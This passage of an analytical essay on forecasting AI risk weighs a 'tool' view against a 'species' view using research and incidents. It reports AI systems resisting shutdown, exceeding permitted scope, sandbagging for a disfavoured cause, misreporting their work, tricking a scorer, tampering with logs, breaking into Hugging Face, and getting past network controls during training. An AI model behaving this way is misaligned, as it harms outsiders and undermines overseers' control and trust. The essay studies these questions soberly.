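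| What the researchers varied | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do good work, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, against "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Winning would fund a harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The first figure is what we would expect from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. So a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by that ranking, which is the best evidence for Ruth's view so far. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) also found that models' stated preferences predict their later actions less well than preferences inferred from their choices.

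The last row fits her view less well. The models did worse work for a harmful cause even after Zhou and Ackerman excluded outright refusals. Developers had probably trained models to oppose the chosen causes, so the aim was intended, but the user was not told that the work was worse. Omar could add that the rewards on offer were remote, while the models in Wang's experiments had to do the tedious work themselves.

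A more telling experiment would be to give an agent a long job with a tedious part that it could skip and then report as done. If agents cheated more on tedious jobs than on equally difficult creative ones, an unintended preference would be affecting their behavior in a way that harms the user.

### How well models pursue the goals they are given

An AI system that can't keep pursuing an assigned goal for long is unlikely to keep pursuing one of its own. But a system may fail at a long task either because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this ambiguity by measuring how far a model uses its abilities. A model that can do every step of a long calculation but guesses the answer would score low, while one that tries every step and gets some wrong might score high. Most of the models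 tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not fully use their abilities.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examined an agent's internal activity, using probes to try to read information about its goal. The agent coped when the researchers altered the task without making it harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. Cues that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task could distract it.

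Agents can also drift away from a goal during a long task. Arike and colleagues found that several did so in a simulated stock-trading job, mainly because they copied patterns in the text that had accumulated in their context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) re-examines this in more recent models. According to its subtitle, pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goals.

These results fit Ruth's view, since they describe machines that lose track of what they are doing. However, developers are trying hard to fix this because customers want agents that finish the job. Omar expects that once an agent has learned to ignore distractions, it will also be harder to talk out of a mistaken goal. Ruth expects developers to be able to make agents more focused without making them harder to correct. Tests should therefore record whether agents get worse at accepting correction as they get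 better at sticking to a task.

### Whether failures are systematic or random

If AI systems fail by pursuing the wrong goal, their failures should point in the same direction each time. If they fail because they are unreliable, the failures should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a model the same question at least thirty times and splitting its error into two parts:

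error = bias² + variance.

A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high has bias, while one that reads three too high in the morning and three too low at night has variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of an AI system's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more systematic on easy questions, but on hard ones they stayed about as random or became more so. They conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

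The random share of a model's error can rise even as its bias and variance both fall, so a rising share doesn't by itself support the tool view or the comparison with Knight Capital's faulty trading software. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.02, and a large one 0.002 and 0.008. The large model has a quarter of the total error, but the random share is 80% instead of 50%.

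*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a Less Wrong post by RobertM, objects that the paper switches between this technical sense of "incoherent" and the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the main result. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The scatter would then come from the questions and would not be evidence about the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the random errors have several causes that need different remedies.

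In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the paper's research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. They stood by the central result. One of them added that if a system were secretly pursuing its own aim, its errors would show up as bias, because it would keep reaching the same unwanted outcome. That is true only if the test gives the system an occasion to pursue that aim, and a multiple-choice science question gives it little.

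Another commenter doubted that incoherence would make AI safe, since people who live beside an anthill can disregard the ants' wishes without having a single consistent purpose. This argument is close to Russell's gorilla comparison, and it means Omar could accept the result without lowering his forecast much.

The most important qualification, which Hägele and colleagues make themselves, is that their tasks had well-defined right answers. They worry that where developers specify a training goal badly, pursuit of the wrong goal would come to make up most of the error as models improve, which is Russell's King Midas problem. The models they tested are also older and much weaker than the ones companies now use. Repeating the measurement on current agents with badly specified goals would test Ruth and Omar's disagreement far more directly.

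### Tests in which models resisted or disobeyed

Some experiments have looked for disobedience. In one by Schlatter and colleagues, models worked through a series of questions and learned partway through that asking for the next one would run a script to shut them down. Some models still managed to answer later questions, which the researchers counted as resistance.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. It distinguishes this from the much stronger claim that they will resist when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. It also notes that most results for the other twelve models tested might count as evidence against widespread resistance.

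The usual objection is that such scenarios are contrived. A model told to answer a series of questions, which then learns that the next one will switch it off, may just be carrying on with the questions. Ruth would expect the resistance to disappear if a legitimate user clearly ordered the model to stop, gave a reason, and said that the order overrides the task. If the resistance persisted under those conditions and across many wordings, she would have to concede part of her position.

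A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to those conditions. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, AISI ran OpenAI's models through simulated cybersecurity work before the public release of GPT-6 Astra and counted how often each model attacked a software supply chain (the shared code that other programs depend on) without permission. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs.

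In some runs Astra carried on after reading that anything not on a list was off limits. Sometimes it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. But the attacks were simulated, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and AISI says that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of its behaviour. The runs therefore do not show that Astra would act the same way outside a simulation.

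### Two events outside the tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although the test was artificial, the break-in affected a real company, so the objection about contrived scenarios is much weaker here.

Three outside investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had shared an unauthorised message board, which they used to coordinate the attack over several days. According to the summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it and tried to tamper with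 the logs.

Ruth can say that the agents were doing what their training had rewarded, getting a high score. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* similarly suggests that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. The post itself, written by another of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot. Omar can say that nobody intended this aim, that many agents pursued it together for days, and that it harmed an outsider. He doesn't need to claim that the agents wanted anything besides a good score.

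Both descriptions are probably accurate. The incident looks most like the danger Russell describes, in which a badly stated objective is enough to cause harm. It also fits poorly with the idea that capable agents mostly fail at random, since hundreds of agents worked for days on the same wrong problem.

Ruth and Omar disagree about goals that people *can't correct*, so the question now is whether OpenAI can correct this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether the behaviour came from particular training runs that rewarded it, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies address the cause. Ruth's 2% will look better if changing the reward removes the behaviour from later models, even in situations nobody trained for, while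 Omar's 60% will look better if the behaviour returns in a new form each time.

The second event was OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

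It had also become less "lazy", giving up less often when a task got difficult. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain as saying that it is still difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. At least in this model, persistence improved while obedience got worse, which bears on whether agents that stick to their tasks get harder to correct.

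Ruth would stress that OpenAI found the problem before release and withheld the model, as a manufacturer withholds a car with bad brakes, while Omar would stress that the more capable model was less obedient. A single model can't show whether the trade-off between capability and obedience is permanent. If OpenAI or another company releases a more persistent agent that also stays within its limits better, that would support the tool view. Several failures in a row would support Omar's view.

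People did not always stop misbehaviour quickly. On 20 September another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got through a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused much of its work on its most capable models. That was soon enough for a conversation with a chatbot, but it might not be for a model that could copy itself elsewhere.

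### How capable AI systems are

The best-known measure of capability is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for its GPT-5 (August 2025).

The rate of growth depends on the period. Researchers at METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a figure that *Inherited Goal Drift* cites. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) put it at a little over four months for a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80% of the time. At these rates, the horizon would grow about threefold, seventeenfold and eightfold in a year, respectively.

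In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This limit comes from the tasks, so it is not a reason to think that models have stopped improving.

Nearly everyone who uses the three labels expects AI to overtake people eventually, so the trend contradicts few of their views. It does count against sceptics who thought this was centuries away. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a worker who failed at half of their two-day tasks would lose the job, and that well-defined tasks leave out much of what makes work hard. Employers could test this better by recording how long agents work on ordinary, messy jobs before somebody has to step in.

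AI companies publish such figures about their own research, the area that matters most to the AI Futures Project. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities.

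Anthropic has nonetheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of development. This is consistent with AI doing a substantial share of the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly, and writing code is only part of research.

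The figures therefore fit both accounts of the next few years. Those who call AI a normal technology can point out that people are still the bottleneck, while those who expect AI to improve itself can point out that Claude's share grew from almost nothing to a quarter in seven months. If the share goes well past half and the pace still doesn't double, the case for a rapid takeoff will be much weaker. A lasting doubling of the pace would seriously weaken the normal-technology view, as its proponents acknowledge.

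### How fast AI is spreading

Evidence from software, where AI is most advanced, so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread slowly. A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and there was no matching rise in downloads.

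Adoption by firms is also gradual. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the same Census question. If the share kept rising by six points a year, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years. These figures count any use of AI, and many of those firms may only be drafting emails with it.

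The AI Futures Project need not dispute any of this, since Anthropic's 80% suggests that the companies that build AI adopt it much faster than the rest of the economy. Slow adoption also offers little protection from an agent that breaks out of a test, since Hugging Face didn't have to adopt anything to be affected. The evidence on diffusion therefore supports the tool view on jobs and growth, but it is much less informative about whether people will keep control.

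### The findings against the four assumptions

We have less evidence on the last of the four assumptions, that AI reproduces or undergoes something like natural selection. Mazeika and colleagues found that models gave moderately high scores to outcomes in which AIs similar to themselves spread, but this evidence again came from multiple-choice questions. GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to Hendrycks's scenario, in which companies copy whichever system gets more done, even if it bends the rules. The company that had Astra held it back, at least for now. Hendrycks's argument would gain support if customers moved to a rival whose agents overstep their limits more often.

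| Assumption | Findings that suit the tool view | Findings that suit the species view | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of its own | Zhou and Ackerman could not motivate models with outcomes they ranked high; preferences shift with the setting | Consistent preferences that nobody chose; agents at Hugging Face pursued an unintended aim for days | Whether an unintended aim survives a change of setting and an attempt to train it away |
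| Capability compared with humans | Most models in a 2025 test did not fully use their abilities; no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development | Time horizons have passed what METR can measure; Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research | How long agents do untidy work without help; whether the pace doubles as AI takes over more than half of research |
| Human control | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped a training run; AI is spreading slowly through firms | Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulation were more frequent than those of earlier models; agents reached real systems | Whether more persistent agents can also become more obedient |
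| Reproduction or selection | Companies decide which models to copy, and one rejected a model that overstepped | Models favour the spread of similar AIs when asked; customers want agents that don't give up | Whether agents that break rules win customers from those that don't |

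## Whether evidence about AI itself escapes the same difficulty

The sixth step of the argument relies on evidence about AI itself to settle the dispute, which assumes that people can interpret that evidence without first choosing what to compare AI with. But Ruth and Omar can read every finding in the last section and keep their views. Someone who defends base rates will say this is unsurprising, because interpreting the evidence also requires a judgement of similarity.

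### From today's models to later ones

Nobody can experiment on superhuman AI. A researcher who draws a conclusion about a later model from studying a current one is using "AI systems so far" as a reference class, and has to decide how much the later model will resemble those systems.

The choice of reference class also affects how people interpret evidence about AI itself. In AISI's simulations, unauthorised attacks became more frequent over three successive OpenAI models. Omar treats this as a trend and expects the next capable model to attack even more often. Ruth classes the attacks with software faults that engineers have noticed and started to fix, and such faults usually become rarer. Three models are too few to show whether Omar or Ruth is right.

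Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, is wary of this kind of inference when it extends a pattern past a change in whatever produced it. His example is Moore's law, the trend of computer chips becoming more powerful. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But human engineers produce that trend, and their pace depends partly on how fast they think. Extending it past the arrival of superintelligent engineers assumes that speed of thought makes no difference.

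By this standard, we can make fairly strong inferences about the next model if its developers use the same methods and it is only slightly more capable. A habit that researchers find in ten models from several companies will probably appear in an eleventh. The inference is much weaker if the developers change their training methods, if AI takes over the research, or if the new model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

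Yudkowsky's other standard, the barrel, gives a rough idea of how large a step is too large. The new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. METR's time horizon grew about sixtyfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Another sixtyfold step from GPT-5's 214 minutes would bring it to about 218 hours, or between five and six working weeks. So a system that does a month's work unaided is, on this one measure, within the range of differences researchers have already seen, but a system that outperforms all of humanity is well outside it.

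Despite this, AI systems are a better class to learn from than inventions or animals. With inventions and animals, we couldn't tell whether having aims causes the danger or being made by people prevents it, because no case separated the two. Researchers can create new AI systems to compare, such as two models that differ only in what the training rewarded, and repeat the comparison with larger models. They can also use today's models to predict how next year's will behave, then check whether they were right. This tests their judgements of similarity, whereas nobody can test the judgement that AI resembles a mammoth hunter in this way.

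But these experiments don't cover what Ruth and Omar disagree about, which is goals that people can't correct. People were eventually able to stop every system that researchers have tested. A model that obeys because it has no unintended aims may behave the same way in tests as one that obeys because it expects to be caught. Testing bigger models won't distinguish the two unless researchers can also give a model a convincing chance to misbehave without being caught, or can read its aims from its internal activity.

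### Agreeing on what an observation shows

Suppose researchers overcome all this and collect good evidence. It will bring people together only if they agree on what it shows. The rule for updating a belief is simple if we use odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | goals) / P(observation | no goals).

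"Goals" stands for the hypothesis that advanced AI will have goals of its own. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the observation is if AI will have such goals than if it won't.

Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will have goals of its own, and a worrier thinks there is a 90% chance. They make four independent observations, and both think each one is three times as likely if AI will have such goals as if it won't. Together, the observations multiply each person's odds by 81. The doubter's odds rise from 1/9 to 9, a probability of 90%, and the worrier's rise from 9 to 729, or 99.9%. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 10.

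The worrier's odds were 81 times the doubter's before the observations and still are afterwards. Evidence that two people read the same way never changes the ratio of their odds. It brings their probabilities together by pushing both towards certainty, where a factor of 81 in the odds makes little practical difference. The same four observations would raise Ruth's probability from 2% to 62% and Omar's from 60% to 99%.

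All this depends on the shared factor of three. The doubter might see the same four observations and read them differently.

| How the doubter reads the observations | Where he ends, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| Each is three times likelier if AI will have goals of its own | 90% |
| The first is three times likelier, and the others only repeat it | 25% |
| Each is 1.1 times likelier | 14% |
| Each is slightly less likely (0.8 times) | 4% |

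With a ratio of 1.1, he would need about 46 observations to move as far as four moved him before. If the worrier still uses a ratio of 3 and ends at 99.9%, the two are 86 percentage points apart, further than when they started, although neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

Each of these readings is easy to find in the dispute about AI. A doubter can give the Hugging Face attack a ratio near one by arguing that agents trained to get high scores would have done it whether or not later systems will have goals of their own. He can give OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra a ratio below one if he thinks it shows that people catch these problems in time. If several findings come from the same company's models, he can fairly say that they are closer to one observation than to four. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in *Results from an adversarial collaboration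 on AI risk*. They did not ask participants how far the crux questions depended on one another, so they can't say how people would respond if several came true together.

The same difficulty arose in their study. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well but disagreed about how strong those arguments were. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics tended to distrust.

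Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) prove in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even unlimited evidence need not overcome such differences. People's beliefs merge as signals accumulate without end if they know how likely each signal is under each hypothesis, but if they are even slightly uncertain about those likelihoods, they can still disagree substantially after infinitely many signals.

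Suppose 60% of models resist shutdown in some test, however many models researchers try. If everyone knew that the figure would be 60% for systems with goals of their own and 20% for systems without, the result would settle whether these models have such goals. But someone who isn't sure about the 20% can conclude that the test provokes resistance in tools too. Running the same test again won't change their mind, because that only confirms the 60%. The theorem allows for this, and Acemoglu and colleagues work out the conditions under which a little uncertainty is enough to cause it.

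If a doubter says that the models were only following the instruction to finish their questions, researchers can test this by removing the instruction and seeing whether the resistance goes away. Disputes about likelihood ratios usually involve a checkable claim like this one. The dispute over whether to class AI with inventions or species also involved a checkable claim, about what AI is like, but choosing a class did not suggest how to check it.

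### The poor record of detailed reasoning

Psychologists recommended the outside view because people who reason from the details of a case make poor predictions, like the students who finished their theses later than they expected. The sixth step appears to require everyone to go back to reasoning that way.

Yudkowsky answered in 2008 by dividing problems into three kinds. If the parts of a problem are individually predictable, detailed reasoning can give an exact answer about something that has never happened, as when engineers plotted the path of the first moon rocket before its launch. If the problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic about it, they should use the outside view. If the causes themselves have changed, he thought neither method would work. For these problems he recommended what he called the weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures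 the causes at work and draws only loose conclusions, without numbers, where nearly all the considerations point the same way.

His example is an AI that does an engineer's job a million times faster. He would confidently predict that technology would then improve faster than it does now, but not how much faster or along what curve, since progress might shoot up to the limits of physics and stop. Unlike a student's plan to finish an essay ten days early, this prediction doesn't need every step to go right.

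It also falls well short of giving a probability of catastrophe. The evidence on most of the questions Ruth and Omar disagree about doesn't point almost entirely one way, so a careful user of the weak inside view would have to stay silent on them. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had partly worked out this justification after he had given up numerical forecasts.

There is also little evidence that the method works. Yudkowsky wondered how it had done in the past against simple extrapolation, and found it hard to think of a case where the two had disagreed. One reader of his account doubted that it beat chance. Another, also sceptical, wanted a list of past questions, with what each style of analysis had suggested at the time and who turned out to be right, and remarked that this would be taking an outside view of the inside view. Someone would have to choose the questions, so the reference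 class problem would arise there too.

Robin Hanson saw the two views as ends of a continuum, so he does not have to choose between them. In the comments on *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he puts reasoning from surface features that many others have found useful at one end. At the other end he puts concepts about a thing's inner workings, with longer chains of inference. He would judge how well grounded a concept is by asking what details it leaves out, how ambiguous it is and how well it has served other people.

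Hanson had explained the idea in 2008 with a hammer. We need its length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask with the same colouring is similar to the hammer for decorating a room, but not for packing a toolbox. So he thought it was a mistake to ask whether a comparison is deep or superficial without saying what it is for. For the future of AI, he relied on concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on other subjects over decades.

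Yudkowsky replied by asking where the concepts come from. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. But a thin ten-foot pin has little volume or mass and would still be a great nuisance in a toolbox. We notice that shape matters because we picture ourselves trying to pack it. He argued that, in the same way, someone who groups brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as "singularities" already has a picture of what drives them all, and that using the word for all four is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

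Yudkowsky is right that a causal picture comes first, and Hanson is right that some pictures deserve more trust than others. Hanson's standard also lets us compare arguments about AI by the record of the ideas behind them. Russell's worry about badly stated objectives relies on an idea that has worked well for schools and test scores, and the Hugging Face agents fit it. Hendrycks's argument relies on natural selection, which has an excellent record in biology and a much shorter one for products that companies choose to copy. The idea that an AI will resist correction to protect its goals has the shortest record, because it concerns systems that mostly don't exist yet. A forecaster could reasonably give the three arguments different weights for this reason alone.

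Neither Hanson's nor Yudkowsky's concepts were a good guide to how AI would arrive. By Hanson's summary, they agreed that the feasible routes included writing the program directly, from a few big insights and many small ones, and copying human brains into software. Hanson guessed that copied brains would come first, while Yudkowsky favoured direct programming. Companies trained today's leading models on enormous amounts of text, which fits neither description well.

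Past mistakes can still be a useful check on a detailed argument. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled a claim that recent AI reached roughly the intelligence of an insect when computers reached roughly the power of an insect's brain. If so, human-level intelligence might arrive as soon as computers match the human brain. The commenter pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had said in 1998 that computers matched insects in both respects in the 1970s. Moravec had said much the same about the machines of the 1980s, and in the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to build robots with insect-level intelligence as a first step towards humanlike ones. Across these decades, people seem to have found insect-level intelligence whenever they expected it.

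Another participant replied that Bostrom had probably only meant "pretty dumb", and that somebody had since compared AI systems with bees on the same visual task. The first commenter agreed that such careful work makes the earlier cases less relevant, which seems right. A record of similar mistakes is a good reason to check an argument, but it matters less as people check it. Once the facts are known, the label "claims about insect-level AI" adds no further evidence, just as the labels "tool" and "species" added none.

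### Naming the method

Years before he helped write *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the phrases "outside view" and "inside view". People around him used "outside view" to mean forecasting from a reference class, but also extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a survey of experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. People had described one well-known model of when advanced AI would arrive as both an outside view and an inside view.

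Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he heard involved a reference class. He mainly objected that the experiments support using reference classes, but people were treating them as support for the other methods too. Someone who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" may have a set of data or may only find the idea strange. He thought every method on his list was sometimes appropriate, but wanted people to say which one they were using.

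His list of replacements includes "analogy", which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, where the cases can be few and the similarities loose. His example is someone who can't decide whether to think of AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species. He therefore treats the choice between tool and species as a matter of analogy, which seems right for superhuman AI, even though economists have proper statistics on technologies and ecologists have them on species.

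Yudkowsky predicted in the comments that changing the words would not help, because people would call whatever they were doing "reference class forecasting", pick the class that gave the answer they wanted, and claim the authority of the superforecasters as before. Kokotajlo answered that the more precise term at least prompts people to ask why this class is the best one to use.

Another commenter doubted that there is a sharp line between analogies and proper reference classes. Even to predict how late you will buy this year's Christmas presents, you have to decide whether to count the last ten years or your whole adult life. That judgement is much easier than any about AI, but it is of the same sort. The commenter also thought that reference classes are no more open to wishful thinking than other methods.

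The longest reply came from someone who wanted to keep the phrase. He argued that most of the methods on the list are alike in not using a causal model of the thing in question. He accepted that some people rely on them too heavily, but thought that banning words wouldn't settle a dispute about method, and he feared that people who gave up bad outside views would turn to worse inside ones. He also offered some evidence against the charge of reference class tennis. Any political event belongs to countless classes, and the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's tournaments did well without a clear rule for choosing among them.

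This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that choosing a class always ruins a forecast. It helps less with AI, because Tetlock's forecasters could learn from their scores which sorts of class tend to work, and their questions resolved within a few years. Kokotajlo's advice is useful for the more modest reason that each method has its own weak point. If Omar says he is extending a trend, Ruth can ask whether its causes will last. If he says he is deferring to experts, she can ask how accurate those experts have been.

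### Starting from a base rate

Base rates can also still serve as a starting point, as Freitas-Groff suggested, giving the odds that a forecaster then multiplies by the likelihood ratio. According to *Outside view as the main debiasing technique*, a post on Less Wrong, people tend to skip this multiplication except in everyday matters where they have much experience.

The multiplication works only if the base rate and the evidence are separate. Suppose Omar first gave a one in three chance that AI will have uncorrectable goals, and thought the Hugging Face attack three times likelier if it will. His odds would go from 0.5 to 1.5, a probability of 60%. But if the attack had also persuaded him that AI is like a species, and he had therefore started from a base rate of 60%, multiplying by three would bring him to 82% by counting the attack twice. To avoid this, a forecaster has to choose the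 class using only facts that won't be used again as evidence, such as that people make AI for use. The classes chosen this way are the neutral ones, which give weak forecasts, but that is less of a drawback in a starting point than in a final answer.

### Predictions agreed in advance

The updating example went wrong because the doubter could decide what an observation meant after seeing it. Two people can prevent this by agreeing on the likelihoods before they see the evidence.

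Suppose researchers plan to train an unintended aim out of a model and then look for it in new situations. Ruth and Omar agree that the aim has an 80% chance of returning if advanced AI will have uncorrectable goals, and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is then four if the aim returns and a quarter if it doesn't.

| | Before the test | If the aim returns | If it stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
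| Ruth | 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Omar | 60% | 86% | 27% |

If the aim returns, they end up further apart in percentage points than before. The test has still worked, because both moved in the direction they had agreed on, and four independent results of the same kind would bring Ruth to 84%. If they can't agree on the 80% and the 20%, they have at least found out before spending any money that this test won't settle much between them.

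The adversarial collaboration on AI risk tried to find such tests, with sobering results. For at least half the participants in each group, the best question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as asking an oracle whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and picks an event with a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, their forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their forecast rises to 29.7%. So there is an 80% chance that one of the best available questions changes their forecast by less than five percentage points.

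The best questions also differed between the two groups. For the concerned participants they were mostly about alignment research, and for the sceptics they were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. An answer that would change one group's view often would not change the other's. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that this is normal when people disagree strongly, because they would already disagree less if one question could close most of the gap. They also suggest looking for very unlikely events that would greatly change one side's view.

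Scientists who have tried the same approach in other fields report modest gains. Most of the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found these projects harder than ordinary ones, largely because they had to argue over every choice of method at the start. The projects usually clarified when each theory holds but produced no clear winner. One participant said that people "don't seem to change their minds much" but "open them a little wider". The survey included only scholars who had finished or nearly finished their projects, so it probably makes the method look better than it is.

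Research on consciousness shows another risk. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from a collaboration between supporters of rival theories, who had to find experiments on which every theory makes a prediction. The theories explain rather different things, so some supporters had to borrow assumptions to predict anything, and they had little confidence in those predictions. Looking for common ground can also lead to experiments on questions that matter little to any of the theories.

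The dispute about AI has the same problem. *AI 2027* makes predictions for the next few years similar to those of the proponents of normal technology, so a test on which the two sides confidently differ has to concern something further off or something marginal. Most of the questions in the collaboration on AI risk will have answers in 2030, and we will then know which group forecast the decade better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should make us trust the same group's forecast for 2100. To answer, we would have to judge whether the AI of 2100 will be enough like the AI of 2030 for success in forecasting one to count as evidence of success in forecasting the other.
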